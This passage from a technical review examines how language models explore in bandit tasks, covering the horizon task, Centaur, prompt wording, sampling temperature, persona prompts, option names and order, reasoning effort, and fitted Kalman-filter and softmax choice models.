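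Namazova and colleagues then ran Centaur on a game of this kind. In some runs, it kept choosing the same machine long after that machine had stopped being the better one. The original Llama model was worse at predicting choices in this game, but it adapted more clearly to the change when it played the game itself.

The test of Centaur on the horizon task used the games that 31 people had played in Wilson and colleagues' original experiment. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a standard learning model did. When it played by itself at a sampling temperature of 1, it did not reproduce the human difference between short and long games. People also choose the better machine more often as a long game goes on and they move from exploring to exploiting, but Centaur showed no comparable rise.

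This seems to contradict the simulation by Binz and colleagues, but the results could both be right because the two studies measured different things. Namazova and colleagues counted how often Centaur chose the machine with the higher true average. That measure combines directed exploration, random exploration and ordinary errors, so it can't show which was missing. Binz and colleagues compared rewards and the information bonus. Centaur could, for example, have favoured the less-known machine about equally at both horizons. It would then have a human-looking bonus but not the horizon effect that psychologists treat as the evidence for directed exploration. To settle the question, someone would need to report Centaur's information bonus and decision noise separately for each horizon.

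#### Does Centaur use the information in the task?

Other critics, Xie and Zhu, argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models at predicting people comes from patterns in the order of their choices, such as a tendency to repeat them. A model could exploit such patterns without using any information about the rewards.

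Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur needed different parts of the prompt by removing them in four tasks, none of which was the horizon task. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. With only the list of past choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But its predictions were significantly better with the full prompt, so it must have made some use of the parts they removed.

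The test with the misleading instruction is also less decisive than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the rest of the prompt showed a person who plainly did not answer J every time, so Centaur did what it was trained to do when it continued that person's pattern and disregarded the instruction.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides evidence against the strongest version of the shortcut argument. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then hid the content of the tasks and the feedback while keeping the choices visible. This removed about 76 percent of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models predict people. The finding is about these smaller models, not Centaur, though Centaur was trained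 on the same data with a similar method.

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication. Namazova and colleagues, however, thank Binz in their paper for feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested too few tasks to refute the wider project but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

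### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Researchers do not seem to have published horizon task scores for general-purpose models released in 2025 or 2026. Oh and Gobet come closest. They trained versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 on data that include the horizon task, but they measured how well the models predicted people's choices, not how the models explored when playing the task themselves.

The findings of little or no directed exploration come from GPT-3 and other models available by early 2024, all answering without written reasoning. Newer models might do better because they can calculate the averages and plan ahead before choosing. They might also recognise the experiment from their training data and give the answer psychologists expect, so a new test should change the casino story as well as the numbers.

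Such a test would need relatively few queries, because each game takes only one. With 1,000 games, or 250 for each combination of horizon and information condition, the margin of error on b₂ could be as small as ±0.35. That would be enough to detect an effect half as large as the one in the worked example, as long as the model did not almost always repeat the same machine.

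## Prompt wording and sampling temperature

An experimenter has to choose the prompt, machine names and sampling temperature before running a new horizon task. Any of these choices can produce false signs of exploration or hide real exploration. Studies since 2023 have varied them and found some very large effects.

### The horizon task with other prompts

Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 with one prompt at one temperature. In *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, Manikanta Loya, Divya Anand Sinha and Richard Futrell repeated the task with three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo) at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also changed the prompt:

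| Prompt | What the model has to do | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name a machine at once | The baseline |
| Chain of thought | Reason in writing, then name a machine | Lower than the baseline |
| "Thinking step by step I choose Machine" | Name a machine at once, with no room to reason | Higher than the baseline |
| Chain of thought with a hint to exploit | Compare the average payouts, with the arithmetic supplied | Lower than people's |
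| Chain of thought with a hint to explore | Pick the machine that appears less often in the record | Higher than random choice |

The chain-of-thought result covers only two of the models, because text-davinci-002 did not output a choice after its reasoning. The results for the two hints come from gpt-3.5-turbo alone.

Loya and colleagues concluded that language models show a human-like trade-off between exploration and exploitation after simple changes to the prompt. They based this on regret, which fell over the six free choices of a long game, as it does in people. They did not fit the regression to the first free choice, so this result does not overturn the earlier finding of no directed exploration.

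Regret can fall during a game without any exploration as the horizon task defines it. Suppose the machines' averages differ by 12 points and the player has seen two payouts from each. The player tosses a coin for the first free choice of every game, short or long, and then picks the machine with the higher average so far. Average regret is 6 points on the first free choice and about 0.6 on the next. This player would still score zero for both directed and random exploration, because it ignores the horizon.

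Temperature may have produced some of the fall in regret in the same way. Loya and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised regret at the start of long games and made the later fall steeper. But in short games, all three models had their lowest regret at temperature zero, so the added noise raised regret even where exploration could not help. The researchers then compared prompts at the temperature that had given each model the steepest fall, which made a human-like pattern easier to find.

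The hint to explore led to regret above chance level, which is odd. A player who always picks the less-seen machine should do about as well as a coin toss, because the forced choices are unrelated to which machine is better. Loya and colleagues attribute the high regret to the prompt's focus on information over reward, but that would explain only chance-level regret. The hint also would not correct a lack of directed exploration. A model that obeyed it would choose the less-seen machine equally often in short and long games, so the regression would show no effect of the horizon.

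The experiment shows that regret in this task depends heavily on the prompt and less on the temperature. It also shows that these models could do much better when they had room to calculate.

### What temperature does to a choice

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, τ, divides the scores first. If the answer is a single token, J or F, the effect is simple:

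log-odds of J at temperature τ = (log-odds of J at temperature 1) / τ

The table applies this formula to a model with a strong preference for J and to a model that is almost indifferent.

| Temperature | Strong preference: chance of J | Near indifference: chance of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 54% |
| 1 | 90% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% |

At temperature zero the two models are indistinguishable.

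The formula also shows how temperature affects the horizon task's scores. If the regression describes the model's log-odds at temperature 1, doubling the temperature halves every coefficient. A b₂ of 0.8 becomes 0.4, so the same model seems to have half as much directed exploration. The information bonus in points stays the same, so it is better for comparing models at different temperatures.

Changing the temperature can't create random exploration in this task. If the slope on the payout gap is the same in short and long games at temperature 1, it is the same in both at every other temperature above zero. A higher temperature adds equal noise to choices in both kinds of game, so the difference between the slopes stays at zero.

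This argument holds only for one-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of it, and a small change early on can lead to a different choice.

### "Random exploration" at temperature zero

Studies have reported random exploration even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always get the same answer. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003 at temperature zero on a two-armed bandit with ten choices per game. They fitted a model based on Gershman's work, in which the random exploration weight multiplies the payout gap divided by total uncertainty. The weight was 6.47 and highly significant.

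Since the output was fixed, this number describes how the model's choices differed between games with different payouts. It can't measure chance in those choices. A model that always follows a fixed rule will still get a positive weight if it follows the averages loosely early in a game, when uncertainty is high, and closely later on.

Wang and Wilson's method of giving the same game twice can show whether a model's choices vary by chance, as long as the temperature is above zero. The comparison is cleaner with language models because each query can start afresh, whereas people might remember the first game or lose concentration by the second.

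### Emotion and persona prompts

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether emotional text changes a model's behaviour. In the prompt, each bandit game followed a passage of about 100 words that the model had written earlier about something that made it anxious, something that made it happy, or a neutral fact. The experiment used three passages of each kind, with 200 games per passage.

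After the happy passages, the model earned more than after the anxious ones, relied more on the payout gap, and had lower weights for both random and directed exploration. The comparison of strategies left out the neutral passages, so it can't show whether anxiety increased exploration or happiness reduced it. It is also unclear whether rewards differed between the anxious and neutral passages, because the text describes the difference as not significant but gives a p-value of .003. With only three passages per emotion, some other feature of the wording could explain the results.

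Another early experiment assigned the model different ages. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave Vicuna-13B, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA, prompts that began "If you were a" followed by a persona such as a 4-year-old. The model played 2,000 bandit games of ten choices for each age and each of six prompt wordings. From age 2 to 20, older personas earned higher rewards, relied more on the payout gap and had a lower weight for directed exploration. Between 20 and 60, age had no significant effect on reward.

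This resembles the pattern in people, since children explore more than adults. The two weights moved in opposite directions, which a simple change in noise would not cause if both were positive. But a model can learn what people write about children without learning the way children do. The result is best read as evidence that a few words about a persona can shift an exploration score.

Persona prompts had less effect on some newer models in a different kind of task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which the player chooses which of six potions to learn to brew. They told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the university students who had played the original game. The effects were mostly small and differed between the two models. A student is a much less distinctive persona than a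 small child, so this doesn't show that newer models would ignore an assigned age.

### Names and order of the options

The names of a bandit's arms carry no information about their payouts, but language models may respond to the names anyway. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Semantic Bandits*, using ten rounds and three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. Compared with always choosing the best arm, a player who tries each arm once loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points and then knows which is best. The largest possible loss is 500 points.

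In some games the arms had random strings as names, and in others they had names such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward", which were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped. Some prompts also included a warning that the names might mislead, with or without the sentence "Make sure to explore". The table gives the average regret for some of the combinations.

| Model and arm names | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction to explore |
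|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, correct reward names | 0 | 32.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, swapped reward names | 395 | 235 | 122.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, random strings | 237.5 | 220 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, random strings | 75 | 75 | 87.5 |

Qwen3 had zero regret because it picked the arm named "Highest Reward" in every round. When the names were wrong, it still followed them and did very badly. An experimenter who used only the correct names could not tell from the reward that the model was relying on them.

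OLMo's result with random strings shows how much one sentence can matter. In these games, which described the arms as fields on a farm, the model tried only 1.4 arms on average in ten rounds. With the warning and the instruction, it tried all three. It is worth testing both without the instruction, to see whether the model explores unprompted, and with it, to see whether the model can explore when asked.

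The sign of the payouts mattered as well. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every payout, which left the differences between the arms unchanged, OLMo's regret on the farm task with random strings fell from 47 to 14 percent of the maximum. The model seems to have treated a positive payout as good enough to stay with an arm and a negative one as a reason to try another.

Each combination had only ten runs, so small differences in these results may be due to chance. Gemini could also reason at length, while the other two models were limited to 150 tokens, so its steadier results may come from the extra reasoning.

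The order of the options can also bias a model's choices. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur favoured the first potion on the list more than people did. Qwen3-32B preferred later ones, and GPT-5 showed no such bias. Because the direction varies between models, researchers can't remove the bias by applying the same correction to all of them.

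### Rigid choices between two planets

A small bias at the start of a game can determine the choices that follow. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, with each visit yielding gold coins or nothing. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing. Each model played 200 games at every setting.

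In one version, both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time. The models almost always started with planet X. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini changed planets after only 3 percent of losses, or roughly two of the 75 or so losses in a game, and GPT-4.1 did so after 9 percent. In at least 90 percent of games, each model spent 80 or more of its 100 rounds on one planet.

In one setting, DeepSeek visited planet X nearly all the time in some games and planet Y nearly all the time in others. Averaged across games, it visited each planet in 50 percent of rounds, as an unbiased player would, but the standard deviation between games was about 0.45, close to the largest possible value of 0.5. People in an earlier experiment also averaged about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.18.

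When both planets are equally rewarding, sticking to one doesn't reduce a model's earnings, so this version can reveal a bias but not a loss. In the other version, X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. At temperature zero the models chose X in 95 to 98 percent of rounds and earned nearly as much as a player who knew the odds. However, X was also the planet the models tended to try first. Without a version in which Y is better, we can't tell how often they would have found the better planet after starting with the worse one.

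Wang and colleagues also fitted a simple learning model to the language models' choices and estimated that they learned slowly and chose almost deterministically. The estimate for determinism was the highest value the fit allowed. The learning model had no term for perseveration, so a habit of repeating the last choice could have looked like slow learning.

The rigid pattern appeared at most of the four settings tested, but two of these settings were practically the same. One used temperature zero, and the other used temperature 1 with a "top-p" of 0.5, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least half. With two possible answers, the more likely one nearly always reaches half by itself, so the model picks it, as it would at temperature zero.

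### Does a higher temperature help?

At temperature 2, Gemini became much less rigid in the game with unequal planets, leaving a planet after 51 percent of losses and 32 percent of wins. But it also played much worse, and its payoffs fell from about 74 to 50 per game. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up about 2 percent of all responses and could explain only one or two of the lost payoffs per game. Gemini also chose the better planet in only 65 percent of rounds, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. DeepSeek stayed rigid in this game even at temperature 2.

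In a longer bandit, a high temperature was useful. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds on five arms. The best arm paid off 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. They also tested their own method, DORA, which adds exploration from outside the model:

1. The program asks the model for a list of possible actions.
2. It scores each action by how likely the model finds the wording, with a penalty if some tokens are much less likely than others.
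3. It draws an action at random, giving more weight to higher scores. In the bandit, the weighting starts at zero, so that all the listed actions are equally likely, and grows over the game.

The results for the language model are averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Rounds on the best arm | Runs that never chose it in the second half | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 or 0.7 | 10% | 90% | 90.0 |
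| Llama, temperature 1 | 13% | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 68% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 70% | 0% | 37.2 |
| Llama with DORA | 70% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy choice | 52% | 47% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 0% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 82% | 1% | 17.6 |

Llama did worse at temperatures up to 1 than choosing at random, which would give a regret of 80. Judging by the round numbers at the lower temperatures, it seems to have played the best arm throughout in two of the 20 runs and never in the other 18.

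Gurjar and colleagues argue that temperature is a poor way to explore because it varies tokens rather than actions. Two differently worded replies can lead to the same action, and an unlikely token can make a reply unusable. Their bandit results only partly support this argument. At temperature 1.5, Llama did better than greedy choice and came fairly close to DORA. With 20 runs, the remaining gap may not be reliable.

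The argument is stronger for tasks with longer answers, because noise that leaves a one-word answer intact often spoils a longer one. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures in which the player types commands to find ingredients and cook a meal, the same model scored 39 percent at temperature zero, 14 percent at temperature 1 and 0 percent at 1.5. With DORA it scored 45 percent. For this task, DORA asked the model at each step whether to explore, instead of following a fixed schedule.

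DORA's bandit score measures the model and the program together. The fixed schedule sets when to explore, so a good result doesn't show that Llama recognises when it needs more information. This may not matter to someone building an agent, but a researcher testing the model has to separate the model's contribution from the program's.

### Separating preferences, bias and noise

One way to estimate the probabilities behind a model's choices is to send it the same prompt repeatedly, which works with any model. If the model chooses J 70 percent of the time for a given prompt, 25 repeats estimate that figure to within about 18 percentage points and 100 repeats to within about 9. Repeating every prompt in an experiment that many times is expensive, but sending each prompt twice is enough to estimate how often the answers change.

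Reading the token probabilities takes fewer queries than repeated sampling, because one query gives the exact probability of each answer. It also reveals weak preferences that temperature zero would hide. Salewski and colleagues used Vicuna's scores for the tokens "1" and "2" to sample each choice. However, many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. The probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the choice before the final token. The experimenter then has to sample the whole reply several times.

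Neither method removes a preference for a name or position. The experimenter has to swap the names and send the prompt again to do that. Suppose a model chooses the better machine 88 percent of the time when it is called J, but 50 percent when it is called F. The log-odds are 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the effect of the payouts, and half their difference, also 1, is the preference for J. Without that preference, the model would choose the better machine 73 percent of the time.

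At temperature zero, swapping the names may not reveal the effect of the payouts. If the model's preference for J is stronger than that effect, it answers J before and after the swap. Token probabilities or repeated sampling at a higher temperature would still show the effect.

The experimenter should swap the order of the options separately from their names. In the planet game, the instructions always listed option X first, so the models' early preference for X could have come from its name or its position.

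### What to vary and report

Some older tests can't be run the same way on newer models. Molinaro and colleagues could not change GPT-5's temperature, which OpenAI had fixed at 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that temperature settings have no effect on that model, so an experimenter could set the temperature to zero and wrongly assume that the answers are deterministic. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can adjust that model's reasoning effort but can't turn reasoning off, which rules out a test of immediate answers. The default effort is medium, whereas for Claude Opus 5 it was high, so running the same code on both without setting the effort would change the effort as well as the model.

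A useful test of exploration would therefore vary or record at least these settings:

| Setting | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | At least a few neutral versions, and one that asks the model to explore | The full prompts and the result for each |
| Reasoning | None and some, or low and high effort | The effort level and any token limit |
| Sampling | Temperature, if the model allows it | Temperature, top-p and whether the service applies them |
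| Names and order | Both, independently of each other and of the payouts | How often the model chose each name and position |
| Payouts | The scale and sign, with the same gaps relative to the noise | The range of payouts the model saw |
| Repeats | Identical prompts sent at least twice | How often the answer changed |
| Invalid answers | Nothing | Their share, and how the experimenter scored them |

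Varying names and order takes no extra queries, because a program can shuffle them for every game, as Austin and colleagues did for each run. Each combination of wording and reasoning effort needs its own set of games. With 1,000 games per set, three wordings and two effort levels would take 6,000 queries for the horizon task, or 12,000 if the experimenter sends every prompt twice.

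## Fitting choice models to whole games

In the horizon task, researchers score one choice per game. Most bandits have no forced choices, so no single round isolates exploration, and researchers use every choice. For each round, they calculate what the agent could have known about each arm, then look for the rule that best predicts the agent's choices from that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did this for people and for language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on two bandits from earlier psychology experiments with people.

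Fitting a choice model to every round of a 300-round game provides 300 data points instead of one, but the result depends on assumptions about how the agent learns. If all games are the same length, choices also can't be compared between short and long horizons, so a fitted preference for less-known arms could reflect a general preference for the unfamiliar rather than directed exploration.

### The Kalman filter

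The usual learning rule is the Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. For each arm it keeps an estimated average, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. After each reward, it updates the chosen arm:

gain = s² / (s² + noise variance)

new m = m + gain × (reward − m)

new s² = (1 − gain) × s²

In Zhang and colleagues' two-armed bandit, each arm starts with m = 0 and s² = 100, and the noise variance is 10. If the agent plays arm 1 and receives 12 points, the gain is 100 / 110 = 0.909, so m rises to 10.9. The variance falls to 9.1, so s is about 3.0. Arm 2 still has m = 0 and s = 10. A second reward from arm 1 would have a gain of only 0.48, because that arm's variance is now lower.

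When the arms' true averages drift, old results become less informative. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) gives the simplest version of the rule for this case, in which the estimate for an unchosen arm stays the same while its variance grows by a fixed amount every round. An agent must therefore keep exploring for the whole game to keep up with the drift.

### The softmax rule

The choice rule gives each arm a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

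score = m + φ × s + ρ (with ρ added only for the arm chosen in the previous round)

probability of an arm = e^(β × its score) / (sum of e^(β × score) over all arms)

Researchers call this a softmax rule. Its parameters are:

- φ (phi) is the information bonus for each point of uncertainty. A positive φ means directed exploration.
- ρ (rho) is perseveration, in points.
- β (beta) is the inverse temperature. A higher β means less decision noise. If one of two arms scores 5 points more, the agent picks it 90 percent of the time when β is 0.44 and 68 percent of the time when β is 0.15.

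After the reward of 12 points, arm 1 scores 10.9 + 3.0φ and arm 2, which is untried, scores 10φ. Without a perseveration bonus, arm 2 scores higher only if φ exceeds about 1.56. A bonus of 1 point raises that threshold to about 1.7.

Leaving ρ out of the model can make perseveration look like a dislike of uncertainty. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues added the term for this reason in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020). They compared eight models of people's choices in a drifting bandit, and the model with a Kalman filter, φ and ρ predicted those choices best. When Zhang and colleagues refitted part of the same data, people's average φ was 0.16 without ρ and 0.88 with it.

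Chakroun and colleagues also found that L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, lowered φ without clearly changing β or ρ. This suggests that, in people, φ measures something separate from β and ρ.

### Gershman's probit rule

For two arms, researchers often use a rule from Gershman's 2018 work instead. Tomov and colleagues write it as:

probability of arm 1 = Φ( w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V / TU )

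Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and is unrelated to the parameter φ. V is the difference between the estimates, m₁ − m₂. RU is relative uncertainty, s₁ − s₂, and TU is total uncertainty, √(s₁² + s₂²).

A positive w₂, like a positive φ, means directed exploration. A positive w₃ means the agent follows the estimates more closely as total uncertainty falls, which is random exploration in Gershman's sense. With w₃ = 1 and the other weights at zero, the rule is exactly Thompson sampling.

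In the example, V is 10.9 and TU is 10.4, so V / TU is about 1.0. If the agent then tried arm 2 and the difference between the estimates stayed the same, TU would fall to 4.3 and V / TU would rise to 2.6. The same 10.9-point difference would count two and a half times as much in the last term. The softmax rule can't represent this change because its β is constant throughout the game.

Tomov and colleagues found that people's weights were all positive and that the full rule fitted their choices better than UCB or Thompson sampling alone. Simulated players using the full rule also earned more.

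### β and the sampling temperature

The inverse temperature, β, can be confused with the language model's sampling temperature. The experimenter sets the sampling temperature before the game and estimates β from the choices afterwards. Like the noise score in the horizon task, β reflects anything the choice rule leaves out. It also depends on the payout scale, so values from games with different scales aren't comparable.

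The planet experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. At sampling temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, their estimate of β stayed within 0.02 of its upper limit of 5 in every setting but one. The exception was Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2 in the game with unequal planets, where β fell to 0.93.

Wang and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature mainly changes how a model's behaviour looks. The upper limit of 5 on β weakens this conclusion, because β could have changed a great deal above that limit without affecting the estimate.

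### The effect of thinking on a simple bandit

Zhang and colleagues took their first human dataset from Gershman. In it, 45 people each played 20 two-armed bandit games of ten rounds. Each arm's average reward came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and stayed fixed during a game. Each language model played 300 games in each setting, mostly between March and August 2025.

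To vary thinking, the researchers either asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for a number without explanation or allowed them to think out loud. For models with built-in reasoning, they set o3-mini to low or high effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash to no thinking or a large thinking budget. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons. The researchers began every prompt by telling the model that it was "a real human agent", so the results may partly reflect how the models imitate people.

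The table gives the fitted group averages for φ and β, and the regret over ten rounds. Two columns show the probability, under the fitted rules, that each agent would try arm 2 after receiving 12 points from arm 1 in the example above.

| Agent | φ | β | Tries arm 2 (softmax) | Tries arm 2 (probit) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.44 | 12% | 42% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | −0.26 | 0.21 | 6% | 4% | 13.5 |
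| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.11 | 0.29 | 5% | 4% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | −0.11 | 0.26 | 3% | 3% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1.67 | 0.30 | 41% | 54% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | −0.22 | 0.27 | 3% | less than 1% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 2.55 | 0.32 | 83% | 77% | 16.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 1.20 | 0.38 | 8% | 22% | 11.9 |
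| o3-mini, high effort | 2.56 | 0.42 | 73% | 76% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.36 | 0.15 | 16% | 27% | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 1.10 | 0.45 | 17% | almost 100% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 0.59 | almost 100% | 99% | 14.0 |

More thinking raised both φ and β in all five comparisons. The rise in β means the models' choices became less noisy. The increase in φ varied widely. GPT-4o-mini still showed almost no directed exploration when it thought out loud, while DeepSeek-V3's φ went from slightly below zero to more than twice the human average.

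Zhang and colleagues label β "random exploration", although a higher β means less of it. Their description also doesn't always match their appendix, which in two cases shows differences between models and people that are too small to matter. They describe o3-mini at high effort as less random than people, but its β was 0.416 against 0.436 for people, which would make it slightly more random. They place Gemini 2.5 Flash below people on directed exploration even with thinking on, but its φ was 1.10 against 1.08 for people.

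φ varied widely between people, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.85. At that spread, roughly one person in ten would have a φ below zero, and o3-mini at high effort would score higher than about 96 percent of people. Repeated runs of one model varied much less, so a model that matches the average person would still be a poor simulation of a group.

The probit weights support the main finding, since thinking also raised w₂ in all five comparisons. The ranking of agents is less consistent between φ and w₂. At low effort, o3-mini had a higher φ than people but a lower w₂ (0.07 against 0.14).

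For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, the two rules give nearly opposite predictions for the example. The probit rule predicted the model's choices better overall, so the model may have tried the second arm far more readily than its φ implies. But the probit fit is also odd, because its w₁ of −0.36 would mean that a better estimate can make an arm less attractive, and the paper's stated limits for w₁ exclude negative values. The researchers could settle this by counting how often the model switched arms in the second round.

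### Exploitation rates and regret

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each agent chose the arm with the highest average so far. On the two-armed bandit, this exploitation rate was between 0.84 and 0.96 for the language models, 0.89 for people, and 0.88 to 0.91 for UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

In a ten-round game, one choice changes the rate by only 0.1. A player who deliberately tests the less-known arm once would score 0.9, and so would one who picks the worse arm once by mistake. A player who settles on the wrong arm after one lucky reward could score close to 1. The rate can't show why an agent explored or whether it stopped too early.

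Regret doesn't separate them well either. With these settings, the two arms' true means differ by 11.3 points on average, so choosing the worse arm once loses about as many points as people lost in a whole game. Zhang and colleagues note that the differences in regret between agents amount to roughly one bad choice.

This also limits how much thinking can help in so short a game, because what a model learns from testing the second arm can help only in the few rounds that remain. The paper lists lower regret among the benefits of thinking, but on this bandit regret rose in three of the five comparisons, including from 10.9 to 16.6 for DeepSeek-V3. When Zhang and colleagues extended the game to 300 rounds, the models with advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret.

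### The drifting bandit

The second human dataset came from Chakroun and colleagues, whose 31 participants played a four-armed bandit for 300 rounds. Zhang and colleagues used only the placebo sessions. Each arm's average reward drifted at random but tended to return slowly towards 50 points. Each language model played 15 games per setting.

The table shows β twice because its meaning changes with the rule. The "full" rule includes φ and ρ, while the "simple" rule uses only the estimated averages. Regret here is the gap between the points received and the best payout available in each round, including luck.

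| Agent | φ | β (full) | β (simple) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | −7.98 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | −10.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | −6.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | −2.76 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | −4.42 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 3,089 |
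| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | −3.46 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low effort | −6.56 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high effort | −4.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | −4.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | −2.93 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.46 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1,532 |
| UCB | −9.98 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2,308 |

Thinking raised φ for every model except GPT-4o-mini, but the models' φ stayed well below zero, while people's was positive. Thinking also reduced regret in every comparison, by as much as 59 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 matched people's regret, although their fitted strategies look very different from people's.

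Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the thinking models explored more randomly than people. This holds under the full rule, where every model has a lower β than people. Under the simple rule, however, all the models except GPT-4o-mini look at least as consistent as people. The results probably differ because the arm an agent plays most is usually both the one with the highest estimate and the one it knows best. In the full rule, a negative φ can account for part of the preference for that arm, so the fitted β can be lower.

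An agent can favor uncertain arms and still get a negative φ if it measures uncertainty differently from the Kalman filter. UCB, for example, has one of the lowest values of φ in the table, although its formula contains an explicit bonus for uncertainty. That bonus depends mainly on how few times UCB has played an arm, while the Kalman filter also counts an arm as uncertain when the agent hasn't played it recently.

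The fit also assumes that every agent knows exactly how the arms drift, but the prompt told the models only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time". Suppose an agent last saw an arm give about 20 points and then ignores it for 50 rounds. The filter's estimate climbs to about 37, because the averages are assumed to drift back towards 50, and its standard deviation grows to more than 8. An agent that assumes the arm still gives 20 will keep avoiding it, and this may appear in the fit as a dislike of uncertainty.

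The models may therefore have failed to notice the drift rather than failed to value information. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the models and UCB as committing to certain arms early, as if the rewards were fixed. A prompt that described the drift would help separate the two explanations.

### Does o3-mini explore too much or too little?

For the 300-round version of the two-armed game, Zhang and colleagues added a measure called QCARE. It comes from Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, who designed it for people. If n is the number of times the agent has played an arm, the arm's score is:

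score = average reward so far + random shock / (n + 1)^α

The agent chooses the arm with the highest score. The shock is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and α sets how fast it fades as the agent gains experience with the arm. At α = 0.5, the rule is a form of Thompson sampling, and Ding and colleagues prove that this value is best in the very long run. A lower α makes the agent spend too long on worse arms, while a higher α can leave it stuck on one. In their simulations of arms that paid off 60 and 40 percent of the time, about 15 percent of runs with α = 2 earned little more than the worse arm's average.

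GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an α close to 0. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's α from 0.29 to 0.39. Only o3-mini had an α above 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it exploits options that lead early without the necessary directed exploration. Yet in the ten-round games, o3-mini's φ at high effort was more than twice that of people.

Part of the conflict arises because QCARE models exploration only as the result of random shocks. Ding and colleagues show where a bonus for less-played arms would enter the formula, but the version that Zhang and colleagues fitted leaves it out. An agent that explores deliberately and with little noise can therefore get a high α however much it explores.

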